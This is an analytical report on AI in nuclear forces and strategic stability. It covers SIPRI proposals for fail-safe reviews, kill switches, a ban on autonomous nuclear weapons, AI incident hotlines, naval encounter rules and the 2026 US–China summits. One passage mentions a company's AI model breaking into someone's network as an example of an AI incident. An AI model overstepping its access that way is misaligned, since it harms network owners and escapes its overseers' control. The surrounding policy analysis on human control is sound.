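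A nuclear fail-safe review is a search for weaknesses that could lead to the accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The United States conducted one in 2022. Su and colleagues recommend that any future review examine failures of AI models and threats to information security. They also say that friendly nuclear-armed states could develop a common way to assess these risks, much as some once cooperated on permissive action links, devices that stop a weapon from being armed or launched without a code. A government can carry out a fail-safe review without a rival's agreement, but the rival has little reason to feel safer if the findings are kept secret.

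The authors also suggest a shutdown mechanism, an idea they take from a 2024 summit in Seoul. Major technology companies committed there to act if a model's risks became intolerable, a commitment widely described as a kill switch. Saalman noted in 2019 that kill switches for autonomous weapons had made little progress. The companies' commitment is new, but it does not solve the military problem. Switching off a warning system would leave a state unable to detect an attack, which is what Chinese analysts fear most. A switch that blocked a launch order would make more sense, but a government would have to be certain that an enemy could not trigger it.

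### A ban on autonomous nuclear weapons

The most concrete proposal in the 2025 report is an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems. It would apply to weapons and the vehicles that carry them, whereas the narrow ban that Saalman and her co-authors discussed in 2020 would have applied to nuclear command. Su and colleagues offer the proposal as an example of a "concrete and easily achievable goal", partly because no country is believed to operate such a system yet. A partial precedent is a bill that members of the US Congress introduced in 2023 to prohibit using government money to launch a nuclear weapon with an autonomous weapon system.

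The ban might be harder to achieve than Su and colleagues suggest. Russia is reportedly developing Poseidon, the nuclear-armed underwater vehicle, and would have to abandon it or persuade others that it is not autonomous. Su and colleagues also say in the same chapter that blanket bans on military capabilities are unlikely because states want a strategic advantage. The ban would also need a careful definition of autonomy, since a ballistic missile already guides itself after launch. A workable version might prohibit machines from choosing when to launch or what to strike, but allow them to steer.

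The authors add that the ban might have to cover all dual-capable platforms, which can carry either conventional or nuclear weapons. Otherwise a state could build an autonomous bomber, call it conventional and arm it with nuclear weapons later. But the wider ban would affect many more weapons, at a time when armed forces are buying large numbers of uncrewed aircraft and underwater vehicles. States would have to give up some conventional systems or prove that those systems could not carry a nuclear warhead.

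*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* gives reasons to expect both support for the ban and resistance to it. In 2016 the general in charge of American nuclear bombers said he wanted a crew aboard the new B-21, particularly because of its nuclear role. But a country with few nuclear weapons might value uncrewed vehicles that could stay at sea for months, because they could make its retaliation more certain. Such a country would give up more under the ban than one with a secure second-strike capability.

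### Legitimacy and the illusion of safety

According to Su and colleagues, officials from some countries without nuclear weapons have objected to the principle itself in closed meetings, saying that insisting on a human decision could make it seem acceptable for humans to use nuclear weapons. Their concern has a legal basis, since the International Committee of the Red Cross considers it "extremely doubtful" that anyone could ever use nuclear weapons in accordance with international humanitarian law. A declaration could state that it does not endorse any nuclear use, although its critics might still prefer governments to work on disarmament instead.

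Other experts accept the aim but say that, without benchmarks and a governance framework, promises of human control offer "little more than an illusion of safety". Su and colleagues largely agree. In the false-alarm example, a government could truthfully say that its president made the decision even if nobody had checked the warning. A useful benchmark would specify what evidence people must see and how long they must have to examine it. Governments may be reluctant to publish these details, because an enemy could use them to plan an attack that left too little time for the required checks.

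### A fear that acts earlier

A rule that a person must make the final decision would do little to reduce governments' fear of missing an attack, because that fear affects what they do long before a crisis. It influences which sensors they buy, how sensitive they make them and whether they adopt launch on warning. A government could make all these choices and still follow the rule. At the Beijing workshop, one Chinese expert said that American advances might turn China's second strike into a "third strike", with successive attacks leaving China no chance to retaliate. The expert argued that China would then have to take countermeasures in advance. An American promise that only a human would order those attacks would not remove this concern.

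Requiring a person to make nuclear decisions may mean little when time is short, because the requirement doesn't give that person more time. During the conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025, India fired BrahMos cruise missiles, and one strike hit an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said that the country had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. Su and colleagues think this gives Pakistan a significant incentive to use more AI to speed up its response.

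The broader 2022 wording could do more if states agreed that "informing" a decision includes identifying an attack, and if they kept the accompanying promise to allow enough time. Su and colleagues suggest that shared concern about launch on warning, particularly when it relies on AI, could give governments a reason to negotiate. In the Arms Control Association editorial, Kimball goes further, urging nuclear-armed states to move away from prompt retaliation altogether. He also proposes technical talks on automated "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation.

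Governments are more likely to accept a slower response if they are confident that their weapons would survive an attack. China could gain some of that confidence by building more mobile missiles, but this might persuade the United States to expand its own forces.

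## Which talks, disclosures and incident rules does her later work propose?

Since 2023, Saalman and her SIPRI co-authors have looked for measures that, unlike new missiles, would reassure one side without alarming the other. They propose public statements about AI in nuclear forces, hotlines for AI incidents and rules for encounters between military vehicles. Most of these ideas appear in the October 2025 report she wrote with Su, Wan and Chernavskikh, which builds on earlier research on navies and cyber risks.

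### Lessons from ships and computer networks

Anthony, Su and Saalman (2023), in *Naval Incident Management in Europe, East Asia and South East Asia*, examined how navies stop close encounters from turning into conflicts. Their main model is the Incidents at Sea agreement, which the Soviet Union and the United States signed in 1972. Senior naval officers meet under the agreement to settle on safer practices, and leave political disputes to others. The meetings helped the two militaries understand each other even when relations were strained in the 1980s. Russia and the United States held one as late as May 2021, seven years after Russia annexed Crimea. Britain and Russia also revised their 1986 agreement in 2021, changing the safe distances to allow for modern weapons. Rivals can evidently update technical agreements during political disputes, which is encouraging for proposals to add AI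 to them.

The record in Asia is weaker. More than 20 navies adopted the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea in 2014, but it is voluntary and nobody measures compliance. China has resisted extending it to coastguards. China and the United States have had a maritime safety agreement since 1998, but China cancelled talks under it in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan.

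Anthony and his co-authors also describe how false data could cause an incident. In June 2021, Russia reportedly faked the position signals of a British destroyer and a Dutch frigate to make them appear to be sailing towards the Russian-occupied naval base at Sevastopol, when both ships were in another port. An officer could have checked where the ships were, but software that combined the false signals with other data might have produced a warning rated as high-confidence.

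In November 2023, Saalman, Larisa Saveleva and Su published a SIPRI paper on cyber-related missile and satellite incidents and confidence-building measures (CBMs). Su and colleagues cite the paper in their account of the 1983 Soviet false alarm.

Saalman, Su and Saveleva Dovgal (2024), in *Cyber Risk Reduction in China, Russia, the United States*, compared how the three governments and the European Union describe cyber risk in official documents. American documents tend to assume that intruders will get in, and they focus on limiting the damage. China's State Council has begun to emphasise "cybersecurity risk prevention", which suggests dealing with the source of a threat before any breach. If both governments applied these ideas to their warning systems, Chinese officials might see an operation against a suspected source as a precaution, while American officials might see it as an attack.

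The study also found that "cybersecurity" in Chinese documents tends to cover physical risks, while "information security" and "data security" cover the theft or manipulation of content. If someone corrupted the data used to train a warning system, an American official might report a cyber incident while a Chinese official might classify it as a data security issue. A hotline would therefore need an agreed list of what counts as an incident. Saalman and her two co-authors later moderated a SIPRI workshop on definitions, regulations and confidence-building measures with Chinese, Russian, American and European experts.

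### Declarations about AI in nuclear forces

Su and colleagues propose that each nuclear-armed state issue a declaration outlining its strategy for using AI in its nuclear forces and committing to safe and responsible use. The UN Security Council could endorse such a declaration. States could later share safety practices and agree on common performance standards.

The P5, the five nuclear weapon states that hold permanent seats on the UN Security Council, have made no joint formal high-level declaration on human control of nuclear decisions. Su and colleagues think the five implicitly accept the principle and want them to confirm it. Resolution 984 is a partial precedent for going through the Council. In 1995 it took note of promises by each of the five, with various exceptions, not to use nuclear weapons against NPT members that had none. Any of the five could veto a similar resolution on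 AI, so its adoption would show that none of them objected strongly enough to block it. Covering every nuclear-armed state would also require declarations from India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan.

A declaration would be useful only if it addressed something that worries a rival. China could say whether two physically different sensors must confirm an attack before it would launch, which outside researchers have been unable to determine. The United States could say whether software ranks the responses that officers present to the president. Other countries would learn very little from a general promise of responsible use, because any government would make one whether or not it was true.

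But specific statements can also help an attacker. If a state revealed that its software relied mainly on infrared satellites, an enemy would know which sensors to blind or deceive. A government could try to limit the damage by publishing its rules but keeping the technical thresholds secret. For example, it might say that two sensors must agree without saying how strong either signal has to be. An enemy could still hope to prevent confirmation altogether by disabling one type of sensor. A government that mainly fears false negatives would find that risk especially hard to accept.

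Rivals would also struggle to verify the declarations because they could not inspect classified code. Spies, purchasing records and military exercises might expose a specific statement as false, which gives a government some reason to be truthful, but software leaves fewer traces than missile silos. For these reasons, a declaration would be most useful as a starting point for talks. If China said it required two confirmations, American experts could ask whether the sensors' readings reached the officer separately or only after a program had merged them. The answer might still be false, but the experts could learn something even from a vague or evasive reply.

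### A hotline for AI incidents

Su and colleagues suggest that pairs of countries adapt their existing crisis hotlines, or set up new ones, for AI-related operations. They think this could be particularly relevant for India and Pakistan. Their precedents are the Moscow–Washington hotline, set up in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis, and a link for cyber incidents that Russia and the United States agreed on in 2013.

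If a Chinese uncrewed vehicle lost contact with its operators and drifted towards an American naval base, China could use the hotline to describe the vehicle, give its last known course and say whether it was armed. American officers could compare the message with their own sensor data. They would have to consider that China might be lying to get an armed vehicle through, but they would at least know that a malfunction was possible.

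China might not use the line or answer it. In April 2001, after an American surveillance aircraft collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan, US diplomats spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. China and Southeast Asian countries set up hotlines between their foreign ministries in 2016, but Anthony and colleagues report that these have apparently played no major role in the many South China Sea incidents since.

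Chinese officials may be unable to say anything until their leaders have agreed on a position. They may also be reluctant to make American patrols near China safer. A new telephone line would not solve either problem. A channel for written notices might partly solve the first, because the recipient would only have to acknowledge a message and pass it on. The original Moscow–Washington hotline was a teletype, which gave each side time to translate and think before replying. Duty officers could also send routine test messages, so that using the channel in a crisis would not look like a concession.

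For naval incidents, Anthony and his co-authors also recommend that governments name political contacts who can talk privately, in addition to military contacts, and ideally publish a statement within 12 hours to limit speculation. Twelve hours might be fast enough for a drifting vehicle, but it would be far too slow for a missile warning.

### An encounter under water

For incidents between military forces, Su and colleagues suggest regulating behaviour, because they doubt that states would give up whole categories of technology. They cite the 2014 naval code and two agreements between the Soviet Union and the United States. The first, from 1972, requires ships to keep clear of each other and prohibits simulated attacks. The second, from 1989, covers dangerous military activities, including interference with command and control networks when this could injure people or damage equipment.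 It also lets the two sides designate "special caution areas" where their forces must take extra care.

The 2025 report gives examples of activities that might need new procedures. In December 2023, Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States tested using AI to process sonar data to track Chinese submarines. In May 2024, a Chinese radar satellite, believed to carry AI processors that identify targets quickly, took images of an American naval base in Norfolk, Virginia. But the Cold War agreements mainly dealt with collisions, threats and other physical dangers. They did not stop either side from watching the other, although a submarine that carries nuclear missiles is in danger once an enemy can find it.

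An American uncrewed vehicle might detect a Chinese missile submarine in the South China Sea and begin to follow it. The submarine's crew could hear the vehicle but could not tell whether it was armed or had reported their position. The vehicle's operators might not know what it had found, because radio signals barely penetrate seawater. The submarine's captain could try to slip away or destroy the vehicle. If news of the encounter reached Beijing, leaders might wonder whether American vehicles were following their other submarines, perhaps in preparation for a first strike.

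A rule based on the 1972 agreement would have to cover uncrewed vehicles explicitly, because the original text defines a warship as having a crew. Anthony and his co-authors also describe close-tracking incidents as involving piloted vessels. The new rule could require a vehicle to turn away whenever its software detected what might be a missile submarine. This would reassure China, but the US Navy would give up an advantage, since Chinese submarines are relatively noisy and it wants to know where they are. China also could not easily check whether a vehicle had turned away because of the rule or had simply lost the trail.

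Countries could instead keep uncrewed vehicles out of certain areas, an adaptation of the special caution areas in the 1989 agreement, but the size of these areas is hard to choose. A vehicle that could detect a submarine up to 10 kilometres away, for example, could search about 314 square kilometres from one position. From a random position, it would have about a 0.03 per cent chance of finding a submarine in an area measuring 1,000 kilometres on each side, and about a 3 per cent chance in one measuring 100 kilometres on each side. Declaring a small area would therefore show an enemy where to look. The larger area would cover more than a quarter of the South China Sea, where the United States and many other countries insist on freedom of navigation.

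A ban on ramming would be easier to agree on, and it could prevent collisions. China is reportedly pursuing an "Underwater Great Wall", a network whose uncrewed vehicles could draw fire, expose enemy positions and ram targets. States could also agree to report lost vehicles through a hotline. To complain about a violation, China might have to reveal where its submarine had been, but it could wait for the next regular review meeting, when that position would be weeks or months old.

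These rules would make an accidental fight less likely. They would do much less to ease China's fear that the United States can track its submarines, because an American vehicle could follow a submarine at a safe distance without breaking the rules.

### Choosing a forum

Anthony, Su and Saalman ended their 2023 study by calling for a new multilateral format in which states would identify and classify naval risks. Two years later, however, Su and colleagues considered a dedicated forum on AI and nuclear weapons unrealistic because relations among nuclear-armed states were poor and trust was low. Countries also differed greatly in their military AI, so they had no common technical baseline for negotiations.

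The P5 format and the NPT exclude some nuclear-armed states, and the terms of the 1980 convention on conventional weapons limit the talks on autonomous weapons held under it. Su and colleagues therefore suggest starting with risk-reduction talks between pairs or groups of countries. The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain could develop ideas, as could Creating an Environment for Nuclear Disarmament, an initiative that includes states with and without nuclear weapons. The P5 could take up the more sensitive questions, and the UN could eventually set up an expert or working group. Meanwhile, a UN study could collect governments' views on which risks concern them most.

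This plan would let governments begin without waiting for a new institution. Its weakness is that none of these forums obliges governments to adopt anything, so they could exchange views indefinitely. American opposition could also stop the later steps. In Shenzhen in November 2026, President Donald Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, while President Xi Jinping urged China and the United States to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). For the time being, the two countries were more likely to make progress with each other than at the UN.

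### The US–China summits of 2026

China and the United States had already agreed on a version of the AI hotline when Saalman and Su published their SIPRI essay *Building on progress in China–USA talks on AI* on 5 November 2026. They write that Trump and Xi, at their Washington summit on 24 September, gave priority to bilateral talks, trade and industry representation, a hotline for reporting AI incidents and a follow-on technical dialogue by November.

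Saalman and Su see the summit as a significant departure from earlier practice. President Joe Biden discussed AI with Xi in 2023 and again in 2024, but only on the sidelines of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) meetings. Trump went to Beijing in May 2026 for a dedicated summit, and Xi made a state visit to Washington in September. Xi went straight there even though the UN General Assembly was meeting in New York. Because China has made a point of supporting the UN, Saalman and Su take this as a strong sign of how much he valued direct talks, especially on trade and AI safety.

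Foreign ministry and State Department officials had dominated the Biden–Xi meetings, but in 2026 trade officials, including US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng, played a larger role. The heads of ByteDance, Lenovo and Xiaomi were invited to the state banquet in Beijing, and more than 20 chief executives attended the state dinner in Washington. Saalman and Su think the stronger presence of trade officials and industry allowed the leaders to address more concrete mechanisms.

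That makes sense for many AI incidents, since a company may be the first to notice that its model has broken into someone's network. But the people who know about a faulty nuclear warning work in military command centres, and neither a treasury secretary nor a technology executive could explain it to the other side in time. To reduce nuclear risk, the hotline will have to connect to those centres or to officials who can reach them quickly.

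The two governments also described the September agreement differently. According to Lonergan's *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026), the United States announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a bilateral channel for SI incidents, while China said that the countries could continue their dialogue on AI and that AI "must be kept under human control". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese account still referred to AI. The choice of name matters less than whether the two governments agree on what counts as an incident. Lonergan points out that China sees AI as a possible threat to the Communist Party's rule as well as to international security. Its list of incidents might therefore include political material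 that American officials would refuse to discuss.

Lonergan classes the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures because they are voluntary and include no way to enforce or verify them. They would not limit either country's AI or change the balance of power between the two. This probably made them easier to accept, but it also leaves either government free to ignore them in a crisis.

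Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during that year's APEC meeting. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He said "the SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He added that competition over AI would not affect the agreement. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

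The understanding covers more than the 2024 Biden–Xi statement, which dealt only with decisions to use nuclear weapons. But being "involved" could mean much less than being in control. Bessent also did not define a "major" action, so it is unclear whether the understanding would apply to an uncrewed vehicle that decides to follow a submarine. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

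### Russia's separate track

Russia is not part of the US–China dialogue or its incident channel, although in 2020 Saalman hoped to prepare the way for talks among all three countries. But on the day of the bilateral meeting in Shenzhen, President Vladimir Putin joined Trump and Xi for the three leaders' first summit. They discussed strategic stability, according to Xinhua's *Trump calls trilateral summit with Xi, Putin one of most momentous* (2026).

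They also issued a joint declaration that nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. But Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no timetable and announced no plans for arms control talks. Putin said the declaration set no ambitious goals and would not force countries to comply.

The promise matters more now that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, has expired, in February 2026. Trump wants a replacement that includes China, but China has just over 600 warheads while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each, according to the Associated Press's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association thought the meeting could at best begin a process leading to sustained talks.

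Russia may be reluctant to discuss AI. It has joined China in calling for multilateral discussion of military AI, but Su and colleagues report that it has also called talk of governance frameworks premature until countries have a common understanding. Russia and the United States have older arrangements that could be extended to AI, including the 1963 hotline, the 1972 naval agreement and the 2013 cyber link. The naval agreement would be an obvious place to discuss Poseidon, Russia's nuclear-armed underwater vehicle. China and the United States have the newer AI channel but no equivalent of the 1972 agreement, with its long record of regular meetings. The three countries could begin a dialogue by comparing the two sets of arrangements, and could discuss whether Russia should also receive notice when an American or Chinese AI system malfunctions near its forces.
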